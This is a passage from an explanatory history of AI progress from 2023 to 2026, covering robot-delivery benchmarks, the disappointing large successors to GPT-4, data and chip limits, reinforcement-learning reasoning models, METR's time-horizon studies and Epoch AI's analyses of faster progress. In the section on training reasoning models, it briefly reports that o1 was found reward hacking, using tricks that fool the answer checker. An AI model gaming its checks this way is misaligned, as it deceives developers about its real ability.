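More movement data would not be enough if the model in charge made poor decisions. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested decision-making separately by asking leading language models to deliver butter in an office using a small wheeled robot without arms. The robot's built-in software handled mapping, steering and obstacles. The models only chose actions such as taking a photo, driving to a point on the map or sending a message, so the test measured planning, map reading and social judgement, and hardly any dexterity.

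| | Average over six tasks | Noticing that the recipient has moved | Waiting until the recipient has taken the butter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| People | 95% | 100% | 67% |

Each model attempted each task five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded only once more than Claude Opus 4.1 in 30 attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between models and people is much too large for that, even though only three people took part. These participants controlled the same robot through a web interface and did not know the tasks or the layout in advance.

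Many of the failures did not involve motor skill. No model detected that the recipient had left the marked spot and requested the person's new location. xAI's Grok 4 announced a delivery and returned to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have replied. When a task required splitting a long route into short stages, models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the target, even when a wall was in the way. The agents that Wang and colleagues tested in simulated rooms also often failed when instructions were incomplete.

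Training aimed at robots did not clearly help. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google adapted to reason about physical spaces, scored 27%, well below Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Sharrock and colleagues note that it responded about as quickly as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it may have done worse because it was built on a weaker model. All the models in the test date from 2025, before general-purpose models such as GPT-6 began to control robot arms directly.

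## 2023 to early 2025: the larger successors to GPT-4 that disappointed

Better language models had helped robots plan, but after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no company released a better model for almost a year. OpenAI took nearly two years to release a much larger successor, which disappointed many of the people waiting for it.

### What GPT-4 added

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's scores with those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on exams written for people and on standard benchmarks.

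| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 | 298 of 400 |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 43 of 150 | 87 of 150 |
| AP Calculus BC, graded 1 to 5 | 1 | 4 |
| MMLU exam questions | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval, short Python programs | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Hard LeetCode programming problems | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| AP English Literature, graded 1 to 5 | 2 | 2 |

OpenAI traced most of GPT-4's exam ability to pretraining, because the model did about as well on multiple-choice questions before training on human ratings as after it. A larger pretraining run therefore looked like the way to get another gain as large as GPT-4's. It also looked like a fairly safe investment, because soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI had accurately forecast its final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

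OpenAI's best-known claim, that GPT-4's bar exam score was in the top 10% of test-takers, was less well supported. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis by Martínez that placed GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of July test-takers and the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys. The correction changes the comparison group but does not affect the 85-point improvement over GPT-3.5.

In July 2026, Epoch AI calculated that GPT-4 had led the ECI for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models had led since then, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, so it arguably understates how long some later models led. Leads also end sooner when more companies compete, so the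 352 days partly reflect how far OpenAI was ahead of its rivals in 2023.

### Orion, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Opus

In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that Orion, a model then in training, would probably be significantly better than the company's last flagship. That November, The Information reported that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes the report, in which employees described Orion as better at language but perhaps no better at coding.

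According to Dataconomy (2024), Orion matched GPT-4 after 20% of its training, which some took as a bad sign because early training brings most of the improvement. This is weak evidence either way, because DeepMind's Chinchilla work showed that a model stopped partway through its training schedule performs worse than one that completed a shorter schedule with the same compute.

Bloomberg reported similar trouble at three companies, in an article republished by NDTV. OpenAI's Orion did badly on coding questions unlike those in its training data, and it seemed a smaller advance over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than its predecessor, but not by as much as it should have been, given its size and cost. All these accounts came from anonymous insiders, though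 they largely agree.

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival company, told the NeurIPS conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports that he expected this because compute keeps growing while data does not, since "we have but one internet". Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reports that he had called the data situation "quite good" when he was still OpenAI's chief scientist.

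OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. It was the company's largest model, but OpenAI did not class it as a frontier model (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview*, 2025). OpenAI promised broader knowledge, a better grasp of what users want and fewer invented facts (*Introducing GPT-4.5*, 2025). The model cost $150 per million output tokens, 15 times the price of GPT-4o (Willison, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, 2025).

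Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, wrote that everything in GPT-4.5 was "a little bit better" but in ways that were hard to point to (Dow Jones' *OpenAI unveils new ChatGPT 4.5 model* (2025)). Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he thought OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that OpenAI had probably hoped to call the model GPT-5.

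### The shortage of text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how much text is left. It puts the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10 to 40% of that is good enough to train on, but training on good text several times is useful, and the paper counts this repetition as multiplying the supply by three to five. If 20% is usable and repetition multiplies it by four, the effective supply is about 400 trillion tokens, which is close to the paper's central figure.

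To use all of it at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model would need 20 trillion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, training would take

6 × (2 × 10^13) × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 5 × 10^28 operations

This is more than 2,000 times the estimate for GPT-4. Training datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At that rate, the supply would last until about 2028, with Villalobos and colleagues giving a range of 2026 to 2032. They expected it to run out about a year sooner if companies kept training smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

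By the same arithmetic, the web as a whole had enough text for GPT-4's successors. A training run with ten times GPT-4's compute needs about 26 trillion tokens, and one with 100 times needs about 84 trillion, which is a fifth of the effective supply. But text that was easy to obtain was much scarcer. Common Crawl, the free web archive behind most open datasets, holds about 130 trillion tokens. If a fifth of them are usable, that leaves 26 trillion, just enough for the smaller run to use each token once.

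Some kinds of text were even scarcer. Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weak coding partly on a lack of code to train on. Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* summarises a discussion in which OpenAI's team said it had gone from being limited by compute to being limited by data. A shortage of suitable text therefore probably contributed to the disappointment, even though the web was nowhere near exhausted.

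As of late 2026, the 2028 estimate looks somewhat early, because training runs have grown more slowly than Villalobos and colleagues assumed. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations, about 1% of the amount that would use up the supply of text. However, companies rarely publish the size of their datasets, and heavy overtraining would use up the supply sooner.

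Villalobos and colleagues also looked for ways around the limit. They estimated that the web's images were equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens of text and its video to about 1,350 trillion, enough only to postpone the problem. Paying people to write was impractical, because ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

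They had more hope for training on text written by AI. Models that train repeatedly on their own output can start to produce repetitive and unrealistic text, but the method works well where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Developers of reasoning models soon relied on such checks.

### Diminishing returns

The scaling laws predicted diminishing returns from the start. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, using 100 times more compute halves the part of the loss that scaling can reduce, while using ten times more cuts it by only about 30%. GPT-4 had used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. In early 2025, Epoch AI expected the next generation of models to use about 3 × 10^26 operations, or 14 times as many as GPT-4. If Orion was that size, nobody should have expected an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

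Bloomberg's comparison with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is fairer, since Epoch AI estimates that compute grew roughly tenfold in that step. Orion (GPT-4.5) was still the smaller improvement. One reason may be that smaller models had improved so much in the meantime. On a high estimate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given result halves every five months. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute gives the same gain as about 17 months of better methods, but GPT-4.5 came 23 months after GPT-4. A model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute and the same methods would therefore have been behind one trained with GPT-4's compute and the latest methods.

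GPT-4.5 did use newer methods, and on the slower estimate of a halving every nine months, the tenfold increase corresponds to about 30 months. The calculation cannot fully explain the result, but it shows why GPT-4.5 seemed a small step to people who had been using GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since small updates had already delivered a good part of the improvement they expected from it.

xAI provided a cleaner test. Grok 3, released in early 2025, used 10 to 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, and Epoch AI found massive differences between them. Yet Grok 3 was only somewhat better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had probably used about twice GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI concluded that scale still worked but that xAI's methods were behind its competitors', while conceding that some of Grok 3's gain came from catching up on methods.

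The leaks were about whether the models were useful enough to justify their cost, which the formulas do not predict. None of this shows that pretraining loss had stopped falling in line with the formulas.

### The shortage of chips

If each generation needs 100 times the compute of the last, the true successor to GPT-4 could not have existed by early 2025. You's arithmetic starts from leaked data, according to which OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as good, so a run 100 times as large and equally long would need

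25,000 × 100 / 3 ≈ 830,000 H100s

or roughly 800,000, as You puts it. He estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips in total at the start of 2025. By one estimate, 44% of its computing power went to answering users. The remaining 280,000 chips, even if they were all H100s, would have needed about nine months for the run, with nothing left for experiments.

You also considered a smaller target of 10^27 operations. He thought it would take at least 200,000 chips and probably more, and the proportions above suggest nearly 400,000. He said that tying up half of OpenAI's chips for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible".

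A training run ten times as large as GPT-4's needs only about 83,000 H100s. xAI brought a cluster of 100,000 online in four months and used it to train Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware costs about ten times as much as the training run itself, because a run uses only a few months of the chips' working life. So by late 2024 companies could train models about ten times as large as GPT-4, but not 100 times as large, and their releases were roughly at that limit.

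The chip shortage is the best of the three explanations for the timing and size of GPT-4's successors, but it doesn't explain why a model as large as GPT-4.5 wasn't better at coding. It also seems to conflict with the OpenAI team's remark that compute no longer limited the best models they could produce. Altman said at the launch that OpenAI was "out of GPUs" (Quartz), but he was explaining why most subscribers had to wait for access. Perhaps chips determined how large a training run OpenAI could arrange and how many people could use the resulting model, while good data was the tighter limit on what a run of that size could achieve.

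Companies have since built much larger data centres, but You did not expect a run of 10^27 operations before 2027.

### SemiAnalysis's account of Claude 3.5 Opus

The research firm SemiAnalysis denied that the large models had failed. Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws*, wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus had improved as much as expected for its size, but that Anthropic preferred to use it to train the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

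A large model can help train a small one in two ways. It can write many solutions to, say, a programming problem, and the developers then train the small model on those that pass the tests. It can also grade the small model's answers during reinforcement learning. Customers then get much of the large model's ability at the small model's price. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the incentive to do this was strong.

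Understanding AI replied that this account did not really contradict Bloomberg's, since both agreed that Anthropic had trained the model and then held it back. It argued that if the model had been dramatically better, Anthropic could have sold it at a higher price, as OpenAI was already doing by charging $200 a month for the best version of o1. GPT-4.5 supports this argument, because OpenAI sold that large model at a very high price and it still wasn't clearly better than cheaper ones. SemiAnalysis may still be right that Claude 3.5 Opus scaled as predicted, since a model can have the loss that the formulas predict and not be worth five times the price.

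### Which forecasts held

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, took the continued absence of GPT-5 as the clearest evidence that pure scaling had failed (Marcus, *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*). Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Bloomberg that the very fast progress of the previous years "just wasn't sustainable". Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face thought models would need different training approaches.

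Altman answered the reports with "There is no wall". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would bet on the scaling laws continuing, though he called them "empirical regularities" and was not certain they would. Both men's companies sold AI models, and Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars.

The sceptics were right that the next large pretraining run would not bring another jump like GPT-4's, and Mitchell was right about the need for new training methods. But the predicted general slowdown did not happen. According to Epoch AI, the best models gained about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, so the faster period began before the reports of a wall appeared. Lewis's doubts about the index apply to the size of this change, but the index shows no sign of a slowdown.

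The most accurate forecasts distinguished pretraining from progress as a whole. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, expected reasoning to define 2025 while pretraining met diminishing returns (Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*). His forecast about pretraining held for 2025 but not for 2026, when gains from pretraining returned. Jack Clark of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2024), accepted that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks but argued that people now also had to count the compute a model uses while answering. Altman's prediction that agents would feel like the next big breakthrough also held up well.

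In early 2025, Epoch AI correctly forecast that AI progress would accelerate, but it was wrong about the cause. It expected that year's leading models to use more than ten times GPT-4's compute and to improve on GPT-4 at least as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 used only about three times GPT-4's compute.

The forecast was also too pessimistic about agents, since it doubted that two more years would be enough for them to do long tasks dependably. By mid-2026, models were working alone for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, and the best scored 56% on Epoch AI's test of this skill (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The forecast was more accurate about learning from mistakes, which it expected to improve slowly. In July 2026, Epoch AI saw little evidence that models got better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly, though GPT-6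 Astra has since learned the simpler games of ARC-AGI-3 quickly.

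## Late 2024 to 2025: reasoning models and a faster pace

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public reasoning model, more than five months before GPT-4.5. The gains in o1-preview came from post-training. Within a year, reasoning models had overtaken the largest ordinary models on most tests of mathematics, science and programming. By then, several measures of AI progress were also rising faster than before.

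### How developers train a reasoning model

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that o1 learned through large-scale reinforcement learning on its own written-out reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the full recipe, but the basic procedure for this kind of training is simple:

1. The developers choose a problem whose answer a computer can check.
2. The model writes several attempts. They differ because the software picks each token partly at random, following the model's probabilities.
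3. A checking program gives each attempt a score of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training procedure subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. It then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely, in proportion to the difference.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a push of +0.75 and each wrong one a push of −0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The problems therefore have to be ones the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If it succeeds once in a thousand tries, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain a right answer. This is one reason to start from a good pretrained model.

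Nobody has to grade the individual steps. If attempts that double-check a result tend to end in the right answer, double-checking becomes more common. OpenAI reports that o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, break difficult steps into easier ones and change its approach when one wasn't working. But checking only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses and tricks that fool the checker. OpenAI's safety tests of o1 found some cases of such tricks, which are known as reward hacking.

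### Why more computation at the time of answering helps

A model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it writes, so if it has to answer immediately, it can do very little computation on the problem. Writing out steps allows more computation and records intermediate results for later steps to use, much as a person uses paper to multiply two large numbers.

OpenAI tested o1 on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students. The model's accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the time it spent on each answer. OpenAI's charts of both trends use a logarithmic scale for compute, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute again.

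Another way to use extra computation is to generate many answers and choose among them. o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a trained scoring program to choose among 1,000 raised it to 93%. Voting works because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Wrong answers tend to scatter, so the right answer can be the most common one even on a problem the model usually gets wrong. Voting helps much less when the model rarely finds the right answer, as with GPT-4o, whose score rose only from 9% to 13%.

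Picking out a good answer can be harder than producing one. OpenAI gave a version of o1 extra training in programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, close to the middle of the human field. If OpenAI had chosen among its programs at random, it would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, so the model was producing many correct programs that OpenAI's selection method missed.

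### What o1 and o3 added

The table gives OpenAI's scores for a single attempt, except for the Codeforces programming contests, where it compares models with human competitors.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH, competition problems | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| Codeforces, percentile | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
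| MMLU exam questions | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

On GPQA Diamond, o1 beat the experts with doctorates whom OpenAI recruited for comparison. Its gain over GPT-4o was 33 points in physics and 25 in chemistry, but only 8 in biology. Scores on MMLU, which depends more on remembering facts, barely changed. This is roughly what one would expect from training that improves long derivations without adding much knowledge, although an MMLU score of 88% also leaves little room for improvement.

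Two other results suggest that the gains were uneven. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* contrasts o1's excellent contest scores with its modest scores on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles.

o3 followed in April 2025. OpenAI (2025), in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, reports using about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning and still seeing clear gains. o3 scored 83.3% on GPQA Diamond and 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in open-source software, according to Beebom's *OpenAI releases o3 o4 mini reasoning AI model*. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to search the web, run code, or rotate and enlarge an image while reasoning. Outside experts found that it made 20% fewer major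 errors than o1 on difficult practical tasks. That is a useful improvement, but much less dramatic than the exam results.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Reasoning models shifted the better investment from pretraining to post-training. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, according to Epoch AI, so they could increase post-training many times over while adding little to the total. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pretraining, and that the new methods could match a given level of performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a reasoning model that costs $20 million to pretrain performs as well as another model that costs $200 million to pretrain, with $2 million spent on post-training in each case. The saving is a rough estimate and varies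 by benchmark.

This explains how GPT-5 could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the same methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning requires a model to make huge numbers of long attempts at problems, which takes longer and costs more with a larger model. Developers also need trial runs and a good supply of problems. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI inferred these reasons from outside the company, but they fit what is known about the release.

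GPT-5's final training run was cheaper than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments.

Companies could exploit this imbalance only once. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would equal it after eight months, and any large increase after that would be expensive. In September 2025, Epoch AI doubted that such growth could last much more than another year.

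### METR's study of March 2025

Exam scores don't show whether a model can complete a piece of work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon to measure this. Its 170 tasks included 66 single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven research problems with an eight-hour limit.

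| Task | Time for a person |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Work out how to convert data from one format to another, and write the script | 56 minutes |
| Make a financial testing tool 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips | 8 hours |

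METR collected more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The people who attempted the longer tasks had about five years of relevant experience on average. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, but researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks.

For each model, Kwa and colleagues then fitted the curve

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

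Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, which was 110 minutes for o3. Assuming a factor of five, *β* is about 0.86. o3 should then complete 80% of 22-minute tasks but only about a third of four-hour ones.

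GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, so reaching o3's took almost twelve doublings in about six years. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all the horizons gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The original March 2025 figure, before METR added o3, was 212 days. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), points out that the 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. He calculates that new models can do 80% of the time what earlier models could do half the time about 14 months before.

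Kwa and colleagues also reviewed a sample of failures. GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed in 12 of its 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 cases, compared with 8 for GPT-4. o1's failures came from harder tasks, so the counts are not directly comparable, but they suggest that part of the progress came from recovering better from mistakes.

If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029. If the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued instead, they would have about an even chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

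### Objections to the seven-month doubling

METR's tasks are tidier than real work because a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. Messiness therefore seems to weaken claims about what a model can do today more than claims about the trend, at least for the kinds METR could test. The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. All 97 of those lasting between a minute and 30 hours can be solved by editing text through a command line, so the trend is weak evidence about work with images or physical work.

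The result also depends on who is timed. When METR gave some of its own software problems to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' results matched the contractors' times better, so o3's 110 minutes may correspond to only 6 to 22 minutes of work by someone who knows the project. The method of timing can also affect the trend. On SWE-bench Verified, where the human times are estimates for engineers who already know the code a little, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

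One bias probably makes the models look worse than they are. METR rated the length of tasks using only successful human attempts, which tend to be quicker. On many long tasks more than half the attempts failed, so those tasks may be longer than their ratings. If METR scored its contractors the same way as the models, the contractors' horizon would be only about an hour and a half, though METR thinks this is too low because its payment scheme encouraged people to give up early.

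The most detailed statistical criticism came in October 2026. METR's curve assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced this assumption with a flexible curve and fitted it to METR's enlarged set of 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Their curve also gave better predictions for tasks left out of the fitting, on all 12 scores they used.

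METR's recordings suggest a possible reason for the flat stretch. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so the total time may be a poor measure of how hard the task itself is.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes, and these estimates rose in almost exactly the same way as METR's published horizons. The chart is therefore a good record of relative progress between models, even where the number of minutes is misleading.

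### Epoch AI's tests for a faster pace

o3 was well above METR's long-run trend, which suggested that progress had sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this in April 2026 on four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The other two were an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

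Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure: a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, and five smooth curves that get steadily steeper. The most extreme of the five was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured its error over the next six months. It then repeated the test, adding one model at a time, up to the present. It also left out single models, or short stretches of data, to see whether this changed which curve performed best.

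The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Across the three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact rate. Using separate lines also benefited from hindsight, because by 2026 it was well known that reasoning models had been important.

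A single straight line fitted WeirdML best, which is surprising at first because the benchmark consists of programming tasks that a computer can check. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If so, automatic checking is not enough to speed up progress, and the training also has to resemble the test. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest change of pace could easily go unnoticed.

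### Whether the pace changed before reasoning models

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated its figures for the ECI. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. When o1-preview came out, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

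Epoch AI's earlier *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates a similar acceleration, from about 8 to 15 points a year, but dates it to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ends before the first reasoning model. The estimate rests on only 17 record-setting models, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

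The method explains at least part of the early date. This analysis required the slower and faster lines to meet, so it could not show a sudden jump. The two lines from the September update cross in February 2024 if extended backwards. A fit that has to join them will therefore tend to put the bend months too early.

But some of the speed-up probably came before reasoning models. In the September update, the non-reasoning record barely moved in the year after GPT-4, from 126.2 to 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus. It then rose 11 points over the next year, to 137.6 with GPT-4.5. That is much closer to the reasoning models' 14 points a year than to the non-reasoning average of 6. The flat first year may be partly a measurement error, because the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130. Even so, the change in slope looks much smaller than two- to threefold when the comparison starts in early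 2024.

The evidence for the jump is stronger. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 and the best non-reasoning model scored 135.2. Even at 11 points a year, non-reasoning models would have needed about eight months to close that gap. The AIME results also show a large jump, and they don't depend on the assumptions behind any index, since GPT-4o and o1 were tested on the same exam.

### Gains outside programming and mathematics

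Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately worked on these subjects, and work in both is well suited to automatic checking. Progress may not have sped up in areas such as writing or management, where good work is harder to recognise automatically.

The early results support this concern. o1's gains were large in mathematics and physics, small in biology and absent for some kinds of writing. A single index can hide such differences. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that some models' relative strengths differ too much for one number to capture, and replaces the single ECI score with scores for four skills. But only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have results, so the four scores depend on extra assumptions, such as that newer models in a family are usually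 better.

METR compared domains and found that the time horizon for using websites and desktop programs was growing about as fast as the one for software, though from a much lower level. This makes it unlikely that rapid progress was confined to code and mathematics. The comparison doesn't show that progress on these computer tasks sped up when reasoning models arrived, because it has too little data from before then.

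### A leap on schedule or a change of slope

o1 meets both criteria for a capability leap in mathematics, since it was far above the trend and could solve most of an exam on which GPT-4o almost always failed. Whether it came on schedule depends on which release one counts. o1-preview appeared 18 months after GPT-4, o1 after 21 months and o3 after 25, so only o3 falls within the two-to-three-year window.

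GPT-5 also fits the two-to-three-year window, as it came out 29 months after GPT-4, and it was the next full version. But it scored 150.0 on the ECI, and the reasoning models' trend line was at 150.1 on the day of its release. By this measure, GPT-5 continued a faster trend that was already almost a year old.

The 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 all stayed within about two points of a straight line, without the slower period after o1 that one would expect if progress came mainly in separate leaps. The faster pace mattered more than the initial jump. On Epoch AI's figures, it adds about 16 points beyond the old trend over two years, while the jump added fewer than five. The difference is considerably smaller if non-reasoning models had already sped up in early 2024.

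## 2026: pretraining improves again and new abilities appear

From late 2024 to the end of 2025, the leading companies got most of their gains from post-training. Their pretrained models didn't change much, at least at OpenAI. In 2026 pretraining began to improve again, and within months AI models were solving famous open problems in mathematics.

### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, is the clearest record of the change. In it, Jakub Pachocki reports the log-perplexity on computer code of the company's pretrained models since GPT-3.5 and links each level to an ability. The perplexities in the table are calculated from his figures.

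| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Models of 2026 | below 0.80 | below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed model of 2026 | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
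| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

All these losses are far below the floor of 1.69 in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. That floor applies to general text, and code is much more predictable.

Differences of a few hundredths in loss per token add up over a passage. For a 100-token function, a model at 0.76 typically gives the programmer's exact code about 55 times the probability that a model at 0.80 does, because e^(0.04 × 100) ≈ 55. Compared with GPT-4, the factor is about three million.

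The fall can also be converted very roughly into compute. Log-perplexity fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while Epoch AI estimates that compute grew tenfold. If each tenfold increase still lowered log-perplexity by 0.08, the further fall of 0.15 would take 10^(0.15/0.08), or about 75 times GPT-4's compute. That is close to the 100-fold step between the early GPT generations. OpenAI may have used less, since better methods also lower the loss. But by this measure it made about one generation's worth of progress in pretraining after March 2023, nearly all of it in 2026.

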